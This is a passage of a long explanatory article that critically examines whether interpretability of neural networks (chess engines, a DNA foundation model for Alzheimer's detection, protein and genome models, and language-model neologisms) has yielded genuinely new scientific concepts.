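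The choice of probe also affects the scores. The most flexible of the three probing methods used by Lomasov and colleagues scored lowest, between 57 and 67 per cent on ordinary chess, even though it received the activations for the whole position and the other two received only those for the chosen move. Its low scores therefore probably reflect the difficulty of training it on a small set of examples, and some of the decline in deeper layers could have a similar cause.

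Lomasov and colleagues also tested the concepts on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorized openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess became less accurate. For knight outposts, the best method's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 per cent across all methods, but in the detailed results it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that the signals the probes detect depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. It doesn't show that the network only memorizes, because the probes were also trained on ordinary positions.

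### Attempts on Leela

AlphaZero is proprietary, so the natural choice for repeating the work is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment, which included filtering the concepts and teaching them to grandmasters.

The closest attempt is Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024). Poupart also contrasted good and bad lines from the program's search, but used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features that the two lines share and features that differ between them. If the features captured what makes a line good, a probe should be able to use them to tell good lines from bad ones. A probe given all the features reached an F1 score of only 0.58. F1 combines the share of lines classified as good that really are good with the share of good lines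 that are found, and random guessing would score about 0.5 if good and bad lines were equally common.

Poupart describes two hand-picked features that seem to respond to piece safety and to threats involving rooks. Both ideas are familiar, and the study included no test with players. It shows that the method of contrasting lines of play can be applied to Leela, but provides little evidence that the method uncovers new concepts.

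In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a newer version of Leela more completely. They replaced the network's two main kinds of component with sparse approximations, which gave them features they could switch off to see how the chosen move changed. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The features from one kind of component averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for single neurons.

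In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Without search, Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and ranked it below a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that placed too much weight on defending against threats connected with White's pawn on g2. An unusual preference in a very strong network can therefore be a mistake, which is one reason to check extracted chess concepts against a search or another engine before teaching them.

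The features that Lin and colleagues name are all recognizable, such as an exchange of queens or a threat of checkmate. But when they wrote a rule for each feature and tested how well it fitted, the rule often captured only part of the feature's behaviour. For example, they describe one feature as detecting a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen. That rule held in 71.5 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 11.6 per cent of the cases where the rule held. Lin and colleagues attribute such gaps to several features splitting one human concept between them. If so, the network distinguishes kinds of forced loss that players describe as one, and nobody has yet worked out whether those finer distinctions would help a person play better.

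## A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

In a January 2026 study, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. They found that it relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* presents these lengths as a new kind of biomarker, a measurable sign of disease. This signal is easy to describe, unlike the chess concepts, which had no agreed description and which the grandmasters had to learn from examples. The evidence that fragment lengths indicate Alzheimer's comes from a small number of people.

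### DNA fragments and chemical tags

Dying cells release fragments of their DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA wraps around spools of protein. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) go around each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. These proteins shield the DNA from enzymes that cut DNA, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 base pairs. Fragment lengths can change if cells pack their DNA differently or die in a different way.

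Cell-free DNA also carries methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags attached to the letter C. These tags help control which genes are active, and their pattern differs between cell types, so methylation can indicate whether a fragment came from a neuron or a white blood cell. This gave Alzheimer's researchers good reason to concentrate on it. *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2024 review, called methylation particularly promising, partly because it stays stable in the blood.

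Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, is a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.9 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA or a methylation tag. In the first stage of training it predicted the next token in a sequence, and in the second it reconstructed sequences. It converts a DNA fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the fragment.

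Prima Mente then trained a classifier on these embeddings, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The team kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. The classifier combines the embeddings from each region into one list, then combines those lists into a single list for the person, which it uses to make a prediction.

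The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89 per cent success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, rising to 97 per cent when protein markers were added. GEN does not define "success rate", so these figures are hard to compare with the results below.

### Nine features that follow length

The researchers first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which supplies the classifier's input. The probes read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were less accurate about which part of the genome it came from. Longer fragments give the model more tokens, so it isn't surprising that the probes could read length. This also doesn't show that the classifier used length, just as the half-perimeter of the metal sheets was readable but had no effect on the price.

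To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same layer. They used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed, much as the knot researchers had done with their network's inputs. Nine SAE features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Something else that varies with length could produce the same correlation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones, so a feature that appears to track length might partly track methylation. The nine features also responded to length in different ways, which Goodfire took as a hint that Pleiades encodes more than one simple measurement.

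Switching the features off would test more directly whether the classifier depends on them. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* mentions that the researchers removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it does not report how this affected accuracy. That result would be worth publishing, because SAE features can be artefacts of the method.

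The researchers also examined how Pleiades arranges fragments of different lengths. When they reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, the fragments lay in order of length along a U-shaped curve. The curve's shape was distinctive near 147 and 167 base pairs, although Goodfire describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Goodfire suggests that the model devotes extra capacity to these lengths. But the arrangement probably comes from Pleiades' general training, on data in which fragments of about 167 base pairs are the most common. If so, it reflects how cells package DNA and has nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

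### A simple classifier

If the signal is in fragment length, a much simpler model should be able to use it. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to go around a spool, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They selected 11 and combined them by logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability of disease.

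Before doing so, they replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose fragments from three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 base pairs. If a laboratory's storage method shortened every fragment by 5 base pairs, the averages would become 155, 160 and 165, but the ranks would still be 1, 2 and 3. Ranking therefore removes some differences between laboratories.

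Ranking also removes any general shortening of fragments that the disease might cause. The classifier can use only where a patient's fragments are shorter relative to other regions, which is a more specific signal than fragment length alone.

Goodfire calls this step distilling Pleiades. In the dark matter study, distillation meant fitting formulas to the outputs of a network's parts, whereas this classifier appears to have learned from the patients' diagnoses. Its success can show that fragment length helps predict the disease, but not that the classifier predicts it the way Pleiades does.

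### Chance findings among 2,478 candidates

Even if none of the 2,478 measures had any connection with Alzheimer's, a test at the usual 5 per cent level would wrongly accept about one in 20 of them, or 124. With only 81 people to fit, a classifier could combine a few of these chance associations and get impressive results on the training data.

The researchers tried to prevent this by bootstrapping. They drew 100 random samples from the training group, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample. A sample of 81 draws contains about 51 different people on average. They repeated the selection of measures on each sample and kept only those selected in at least 90 of the 100. A measure that looks good because of a few unusual people will often drop out when some of them are missing.

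We can estimate how much stricter this is by assuming that each selection was a simple 5 per cent test, although Goodfire does not specify the rule. A measure that barely passes on the full data would pass in only about half the resamples. To pass in 90 per cent of them, the difference between patients and healthy people would have to be about 3.2 times its standard error, instead of about 2. Roughly 0.12 per cent of measures unrelated to the disease would reach that level by chance, which is about 3 out of 2,478.

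Eleven measures passed, more than this estimate predicts. But the measures are not independent. The average and median lengths in one region usually rise and fall together, so a single coincidence could add several measures to the list. Resampling also can't show whether the whole group is unusual, because every resample comes from the same 81 people.

Goodfire also notes that some of the selected regions lie near genes linked to Alzheimer's. This is weak support because the researchers started with regions that matter in relevant cell types, and any selection from those might include some near such genes. A comparison with regions chosen at random from the same 354 would be more informative.

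### Results in 25 new people

Testing the classifier on people it was not trained on is a better safeguard against chance findings. The researchers tested it on 25 people from another group, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group mainly in age, method of diagnosis, and possibly sample handling.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. They applied the same selection procedure to two other categories of measure, methylation and estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type.

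| Measures used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because each person has a large effect on the score. If the group had 12 patients and 13 healthy people, there would be 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked the patient higher in about 122 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 pairs and lower the score by 0.08.

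The interval for length lies above 0.5, so length probably does better than guessing in this group. It is less certain that length does better than methylation, because both intervals include every value from 0.56 to 0.79. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the gap between the two scores also falls short of the usual threshold. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13, so if the scores were independent, the gap of 0.23 would have a standard error of about 0.16. That makes the gap only 1.4 times its standard error, when the usual threshold is about 2. This figure is rough because both classifiers were tested on the same people, so the scores may not be independent. Combining all the measures raises the score from 0.78 to 0.84, which is an even smaller difference relative to the uncertainty.

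Other research also gives reason not to dismiss methylation. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* describes a study that used methylation to detect neuron-derived DNA in the blood and identified every participant with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's methylation classifier used simple summaries, such as the average methylation in each region, and may have missed such patterns.

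The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62, so it does not seem to detect damage to the nervous system in general. But a classifier that had learned something incidental to the Alzheimer's data, such as another illness more common among those patients, would probably score about the same.

### Other reasons for a change in length

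Goodfire acknowledges this problem, which statisticians call confounding. It notes that finding the signal a model relies on does not show whether that signal comes from the disease or from the way the data were gathered. The merchant's network would have the same problem if the merchant charged by weight.

Many things besides Alzheimer's affect fragment length. The review by Liu and colleagues reports that in healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of a meal and fell after two hours. Leaving blood too long in a common type of collection tube lets white blood cells release DNA into the sample. If patients and healthy volunteers ate at different times or gave blood at different clinics, a classifier could learn those differences.

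Ranking the regions within each person would remove any change that affected them all equally, but extra DNA from white blood cells would affect some regions more than others. This could have influenced the 11 selected measures, which came from regions associated with both brain and immune cells. Testing on a second group helps rule out effects of sample handling that are specific to the first group, but it helps less with medical differences that occur in both.

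Other illnesses are a particular concern in older people. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) found differences in fragment length between 48 people who had recently had a stroke and 20 healthy people. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, published in March 2026, used fragment patterns to detect liver disease in a study of 1,576 people. Inside Precision Medicine reports that heart disease and diabetes also altered the patterns in that study. Matching patients with healthy people by age and sex does not guarantee that they have similar heart health, liver health or blood sugar.

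### An older idea in cancer research

Fragment length was already an important measurement in cancer research. Tumours tend to release shorter fragments than healthy cells do, and Liu's group traces the idea of using this for diagnosis to a 2012 patent. By 2025, researchers were evaluating, in thousands of people, a test that combined fragment patterns with genetic changes. *Early detection of multiple cancer types using multidimensional cell-free DNA fragmentomics* (2025) reports that, in an independent group, the test detected 87.4 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 97.8 per cent of people without cancer.

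Goodfire cites the cancer research and claims that the link with Alzheimer's is new. It says earlier work had linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length. However, Liu's review describes a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues that did report a link to fragment length. Alzheimer's patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but the patients had less DNA at two of the usual lengths, around 166 and 500 base pairs.

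*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, however, compared 35 patients with 35 healthy people and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference well within the range of chance. The simple classifier uses differences between regions and ignores overall length, so this finding does not contradict Goodfire's result, and the 2020 result does not directly confirm it.

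The general link had been reported about five years earlier. Goodfire added a specific pattern across regions and a test of whether it predicts the disease. As in the dusty plasma case, the proposed relationship between familiar quantities was new, but understanding it didn't require a new concept.

### Interpretability as a way to rank hypotheses

Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", which means using a model to decide what to investigate first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. A ranking can help even if most of the candidates it puts first fail. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates are real and a laboratory can test ten. Ten chosen at random would include 0.5 real candidates on average. A ranking with two real candidates in its top ten would do four times as well, even though the other eight would fail.

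By that standard, interpretability has to direct researchers to better candidates than they would otherwise have chosen, but it does not have to prove that fragment length is a biomarker. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate, and examining Pleiades led them to prioritize length. But one suggestion is too few to measure how well the method ranks hypotheses in general.

It is also unclear how much the researchers needed the model's internals. Once they had the three categories of measure, they could compare them by fitting a simple classifier to each, without looking inside Pleiades. Someone familiar with cancer research might have included fragment length anyway. After interpretability had pointed to length, the researchers still had 2,478 candidates, which they reduced to 11 with ordinary statistics. A harder test would include other known properties of fragments, such as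 the DNA sequences at their ends, and check whether the model's ranking predicted which properties detected Alzheimer's in new patients.

### Waiting for a larger study

In January 2026 Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way, and on its customer page it promised a publication. None seems to have appeared by early December. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a paper on Pleiades for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, mentions cell-free DNA in its abstract but not Alzheimer's. The disease had featured prominently in the abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 British sites, which could eventually provide more evidence.

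Independent scientists do not seem to have commented publicly on the result. GEN repeated the claim of a new class of biomarkers but quoted only a co-founder of Prima Mente. Goodfire's later page, *Life Sciences*, calls the work the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company originally described it as an early proof of concept, and the published evidence has not grown enough to support the much stronger claim.

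The best outside support comes from *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, an undated record in a European data archive that describes a study of 1,446 people. It reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645 participants, but gives no accuracy figures. The study makes a link between fragment patterns and the disease more plausible, but it used several properties of fragments across the whole genome and did not test Goodfire's 11 measures.

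A useful test would also have to improve on existing ones. NIH's *New Alzheimer’s blood test may tell when symptoms are around the corner* (2026) notes that current blood tests already give reliable diagnoses. Fragment length might add information to them or help explain the disease, but researchers first need a more precise estimate of its accuracy. Narrowing the interval around that estimate from a width of 0.39 to 0.10 would take about 15 times as many people as the original test, or roughly 380, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of people.

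## Unlabelled features in protein and genome models

The features behind the Alzheimer's classifier all tracked fragment length, which researchers already knew how to measure. In protein and genome models, most features match no entry in the standard databases. A few may point to biology that nobody has described, but a missing entry can also have more ordinary explanations.

### Matching features to a database

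A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. Protein language models learn from these sequences alone. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, is trained by hiding about 15 per cent of a protein's amino acids and having the model predict them from the rest. This is possible because evolution leaves patterns in the sequences. If an enzyme needs a certain amino acid to hold a metal ion, organisms that lose it tend to die out, so the same amino acid appears at that position in different species.

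In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small version of ESM-2 with six layers of 320 neurons each. The SAEs represented each layer's activity with 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. Its annotations include binding sites, where a protein holds another molecule, and domains, which are parts of the chain that fold independently.

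They scored each match by F1, which combines precision (the share of activating amino acids that carry the label) with recall (the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature). Ordinary recall is misleading for long domains. One feature activated on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain (part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA). Its precision was perfect, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 would have been 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised the F1 to 1.

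Each layer has about 4.4 million feature-concept pairs, so some would match by chance. Simon and Zou counted a pair only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. As a further check, they repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

| | Single neurons | SAE features | SAE features, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
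| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The middle row overstates the advantage of SAEs, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. About 14 per cent of the neurons in the best layer matched a concept. Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot labels covered less than 20 per cent of the features, although 2,548 features would be 25 per cent. The larger figure probably counts a feature twice if it matches two concepts. A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives the number as 2,309. The gain is clearer in the number of different concepts matched, which rose from 15 to 143.

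### What a missing label can mean

More than 8,000 features per layer therefore had no label, but that number depends heavily on the list of labels. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) looked for motifs, short patterns with a particular function. They trained an SAE to give neighbouring amino acids similar features, since motifs usually span several neighbours. Of its 40,960 features, 6,421 activated in coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, while only 146 closely matched a known motif. But the reference database held only about 350 motifs, and the team could test only 270 of them. Some unmatched features are also unlikely to be interesting, since about 400 features responded almost exclusively to one kind of amino acid.

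At the other extreme, GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions for all 16,384 features in the main SAE for ESMC, a newer protein model from the research institute Biohub (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*). A generated description is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, therefore turns each proposed label into a falsifiable prediction.

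An unlabelled feature can also correspond to a concept that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. One such feature in ESM-2 responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil built from repeats of six amino acids.

Conversely, a labelled feature can represent a new concept. Under the adjusted recall, a feature that activates on two amino acids gets the name of the whole domain, even if it tracks something more specific. A missing label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to be new.

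### A missing Nudix label

Nudix hydrolases are enzymes that break down molecules related to the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They share a short motif called the Nudix box, which holds the metal ion the reaction needs. Simon and Zou found a feature that activates on a single amino acid at a fixed position in this box.

All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception was B2GFH1, which the scoring rules treated as a false positive. But the amino acids around the activated position closely resembled a labelled Nudix box, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the same protein. The feature had apparently detected a real Nudix motif that was missing from the Swiss-Prot entry.

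Simon and Zou describe a second such gap, for the peptidase S1 domain, which occurs in protein-cutting enzymes. Other databases again supported the feature, but neither confirmation came from an experiment. InterPro identifies motifs largely by comparing sequences with known families, so conventional methods had already found what the feature detected. This makes InterPro a useful check on the feature, but biologists could already have looked up most of what the feature showed about B2GFH1.

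In a third case, a feature activated on a bacterial glycosyltransferase, an enzyme that attaches sugars to other molecules. It activated next to the known binding sites for a magnesium ion and the molecule that carries the sugar. Most of the other proteins that activated the feature had no annotated binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where those sites might be. They note that these suggestions still need validation.

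### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues worked with Goodfire to train an SAE on one of the model's layers. They searched for features that were more active in DNA with a known property than in DNA without it. Like a probe, this search starts from a human concept, so it mainly finds things biologists already recognize.

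One feature, f/19746, was active on prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. It was also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have infected them. These pieces, called spacers, lie between copies of a repeated sequence.

Evo 2 might have memorized viral sequences from its training data and recognized them in the spacers, or it might have learned that viral DNA tends to come between these repeats. To find out which, the team gave it arrays with scrambled spacers.

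| DNA in the CRISPR array | Expected if Evo 2 memorized viral sequences | Expected if it learned the layout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural spacers | Active | Active | Active |
| Scrambled spacers | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Stretch after the last repeat | Inactive | Active | Active |

The results favour the explanation that the model learned the layout of an array. They also show that the feature doesn't reliably detect viral DNA inside an array, since it responds to meaningless sequences in the right place. The test covers only spacers, so in prophages themselves the feature could still depend on viral genes that were common in the training data.

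The feature also activated in regions that geNomad, a standard program for finding viral DNA, had not labelled. These regions contained genes typical of prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert viral DNA into the host's genome. Other features responded to the coding and non-coding sections of genes, and the team used them to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

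*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing et al., 2026) independently tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave a noisy signal in others. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, an existing tool. The single feature did nearly as well as the trained classifier, even though nobody had trained it to find viruses. But the result gives no sign that Evo 2 finds prophages better than existing tools.

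Missing labels may have lowered the scores, as they did for the Nudix feature. Lindsey and colleagues therefore examined 305 unlabelled regions that at least two genome models had flagged as viral. They judged 22 (7 per cent) to be likely viral, making them good candidates for missing prophages, and another 92 to be possibly viral. The other 191 had only a weak viral signal, looked more like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. The Nudix box shows that an apparent error can be a discovery, but this larger review suggests that most apparent errors are not clear discoveries.

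### Finer divisions of known concepts

Several features can share one human label but respond to different things. Simon and Zou describe three features for protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One activates just before the loop where the reaction happens, and the others activate at different points near the loop. Since all three respond strongly to the same kinases, they seem to distinguish parts of the binding site rather than subgroups of kinases.

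Three unlabelled features respond to glycosyltransferases. Two of them respond to a similar range of these enzymes but activate most strongly on neighbouring parts of the protein chain. The third barely responds to the proteins that activate the other two most, so it may pick out a particular type of glycosyltransferase.

A third group of features responds to beta barrels, which are sheets of protein rolled into a tube. One feature detects only the barrels of a certain kind of transport protein, with an F1 of 0.998, while two others respond to beta barrels more broadly. Biologists already have names for both the specific and the broader category, so this group reproduces a known distinction.

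How finely the features divide a concept also depends on how many features researchers give the SAE. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that an SAE with few features may use one for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for sites that bind zinc, calcium or iron-sulphur clusters. The protein model therefore does not necessarily rely on the finer division. That division would be more convincing if it helped biologists predict, for example, which mutations stop a kinase from working. Simon and Zou did not test whether the kinase features do this.

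### Noise and ancestry

A sceptic could argue that most unmatched features are by-products of the SAE or signs of common ancestry. Proteins with a common ancestor resemble each other even in places that don't matter to their function, so recognizing a protein's family helps a model fill in hidden amino acids, whatever the family's function. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together rather than the physics of folding.

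The labelled features support this concern. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts protein structure and function, reports that most of the model's labelled features detect a protein family or domain. MIT News describes another study in which features most often corresponded to protein families and certain functions. Many unlabelled features may also detect families, but ones that the databases divide differently.

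Control experiments show that the labelled features are not just noise, but they don't show this for the unlabelled ones. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, the matches with biological concepts disappeared, although hundreds of features still responded to individual types of amino acid. In *RumiFold*, 13.7 per cent of the trained features received a label, compared with 1.1 per cent in an untrained set.

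To test unlabelled features, Simon and Zou showed the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the pattern. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and the correlation depended little on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot annotations. Many unlabelled features are therefore regular enough to describe. But Claude also saw each protein's name, family and known functions, so a feature that only detects shared ancestry could easily pass this test.

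Changing a feature gives better evidence that the model uses it. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features in ESM-2 respond to this pattern. When Simon and Zou increased these features at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict glycine at a hidden position three places further on. Increasing features for glycine in general affected predictions only at the position where they were increased. The model therefore uses the periodic features to make predictions, although the experiment covered a few short sequences and a pattern biologists already knew.

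Researchers can control for ancestry by testing features on proteins unrelated to the ones used to interpret those features. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an enzyme's class from its ESMC features. For 123 of the 974 test proteins, BLASTp, the usual program for finding related proteins, found no relative in the classifier's training set. The correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 62 per cent of these 123 proteins, compared with 88 per cent of all test proteins. Five random guesses among the 161 classes would include the correct one about 3 per cent of the time.

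So the features contain more than obvious family resemblance, though relatedness probably explains some of the difference between 62 and 88 per cent. The control is also incomplete, because BLASTp can miss distant relatives and ESMC had already learned from a wide range of natural proteins.

Hou and colleagues used a similar control when they selected 1,404 features linked to how stably a domain folds. They kept the sequences of training and test domains less than 30 per cent identical. On the test domains, the median correlation with measured stability was 0.61 with the selected features, compared with about 0.44 with all features. This links the features to a property laboratories can measure, but stability is already a familiar concept.

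### Candidates for a new concept

One feature from Hou and colleagues matches 17 different motifs that biologists usually treat separately, all at the end of the protein chain. It detects more than the end itself, because it was active in 96 per cent of proteins with a known motif there but only 39 per cent of randomly sampled proteins. It may represent something like "an end of the chain that does a job". Or the proteins with known motifs, which biologists have studied more closely than most, may differ from the random sample in some other way.

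Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise suggest that some features which help predict a protein's properties, but have no known function, may reflect unknown mechanisms. They treat this as a hypothesis to investigate. The documented results so far are modest:

| Result | Documented examples | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known concept found in a new place | 2 from single features (Nudix box, peptidase S1) | Agreement with other databases |
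| Finer division of a known concept | 2 groups of features (kinases, glycosyltransferases) | Inspection of where the features activate |
| New concept | 0 | None |

The suggested binding sites in glycosyltransferases and the extra prophage regions from Evo 2 could belong in the first row if someone confirms them. The protein TMEM65 may belong there too, although the evidence came from its overall similarity to other proteins rather than from a single feature.

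### From features to the laboratory

No published laboratory experiment seems to have started from an unlabelled feature. The closest case is TMEM65, a membrane protein that was linked to mitochondrial disease but had no known function. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido of Biohub describes looking it up in the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins that Biohub built from ESMC's features. The map placed it near proteins that carry ions across membranes. Experiments have since identified TMEM65 as a sodium-calcium exchanger.

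The agreement is encouraging, but Candido does not say that the map prompted the experiments, or exactly when Biohub made the comparison. If the team already knew the experimental result, the comparison was not a blind prediction. Ion exchangers were already known, so the new knowledge is about what TMEM65 does.

Other work has not tested in the laboratory what unlabelled features mean. Biohub reports that proteins designed with its models bound their targets as predicted, which shows that the models are useful but not what an unlabelled feature means. Hou and colleagues evaluated their more stable domains only on a computer. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of uncharacterized proteins that may be enzymes but have not yet been tested experimentally. They found these groups by searching for keywords in the names of the proteins' domains, without using the features.

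A laboratory could test an unlabelled feature by changing the amino acids that activate it and comparing the effect with that of changing other amino acids that vary just as little across the protein family. If the first set of changes did more damage, or a different kind of damage, common ancestry alone would not explain the feature. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes suitable candidates, which are features linked to the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibodies) unfold. Some activate on amino acids that biologists already knew to be stabilizing, and others on amino acids whose role nobody had characterized.

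## New words for what language models represent

Many features in protein models have no name, but researchers who study language models often think of a familiar name too easily. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather label its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it is probably not the human concept. They argue that people can't understand AI systems using only existing words and should coin new ones for machine concepts.

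In their view, a new word is useful if it has the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. People should also be able to reuse the word in many situations and combine it with others, as English speakers do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". And the concept has to be one the learner can only just understand.

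Hewitt and colleagues argue that longer descriptions in ordinary words are a poor substitute for new words, and ask readers to imagine describing a house every time they wanted to mention one. They also doubt that a complete map of a network's parts would be enough, because biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. They accept that people can name a concept without understanding it, so researchers need some way to find out what a new word means.

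### Teaching a model a word

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, use this to teach a model a new word:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
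2. Attach a request containing the new word to a set of questions, in the form "Give me a ___ answer". Pair each question with one response that shows the chosen behaviour and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of response. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.
4. Ask the model what the word means, a step they call self-verbalization.
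5. Put the model's answer in place of the new word and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had already tried the first three steps in their position paper. Adding one of their new words to a request made Gemma, Google's small open model, give much more varied guesses at a whole number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it would find a randomly chosen number only about two times in nine, however many guesses it had. Random guessing would succeed within ten tries 69 per cent of the time.

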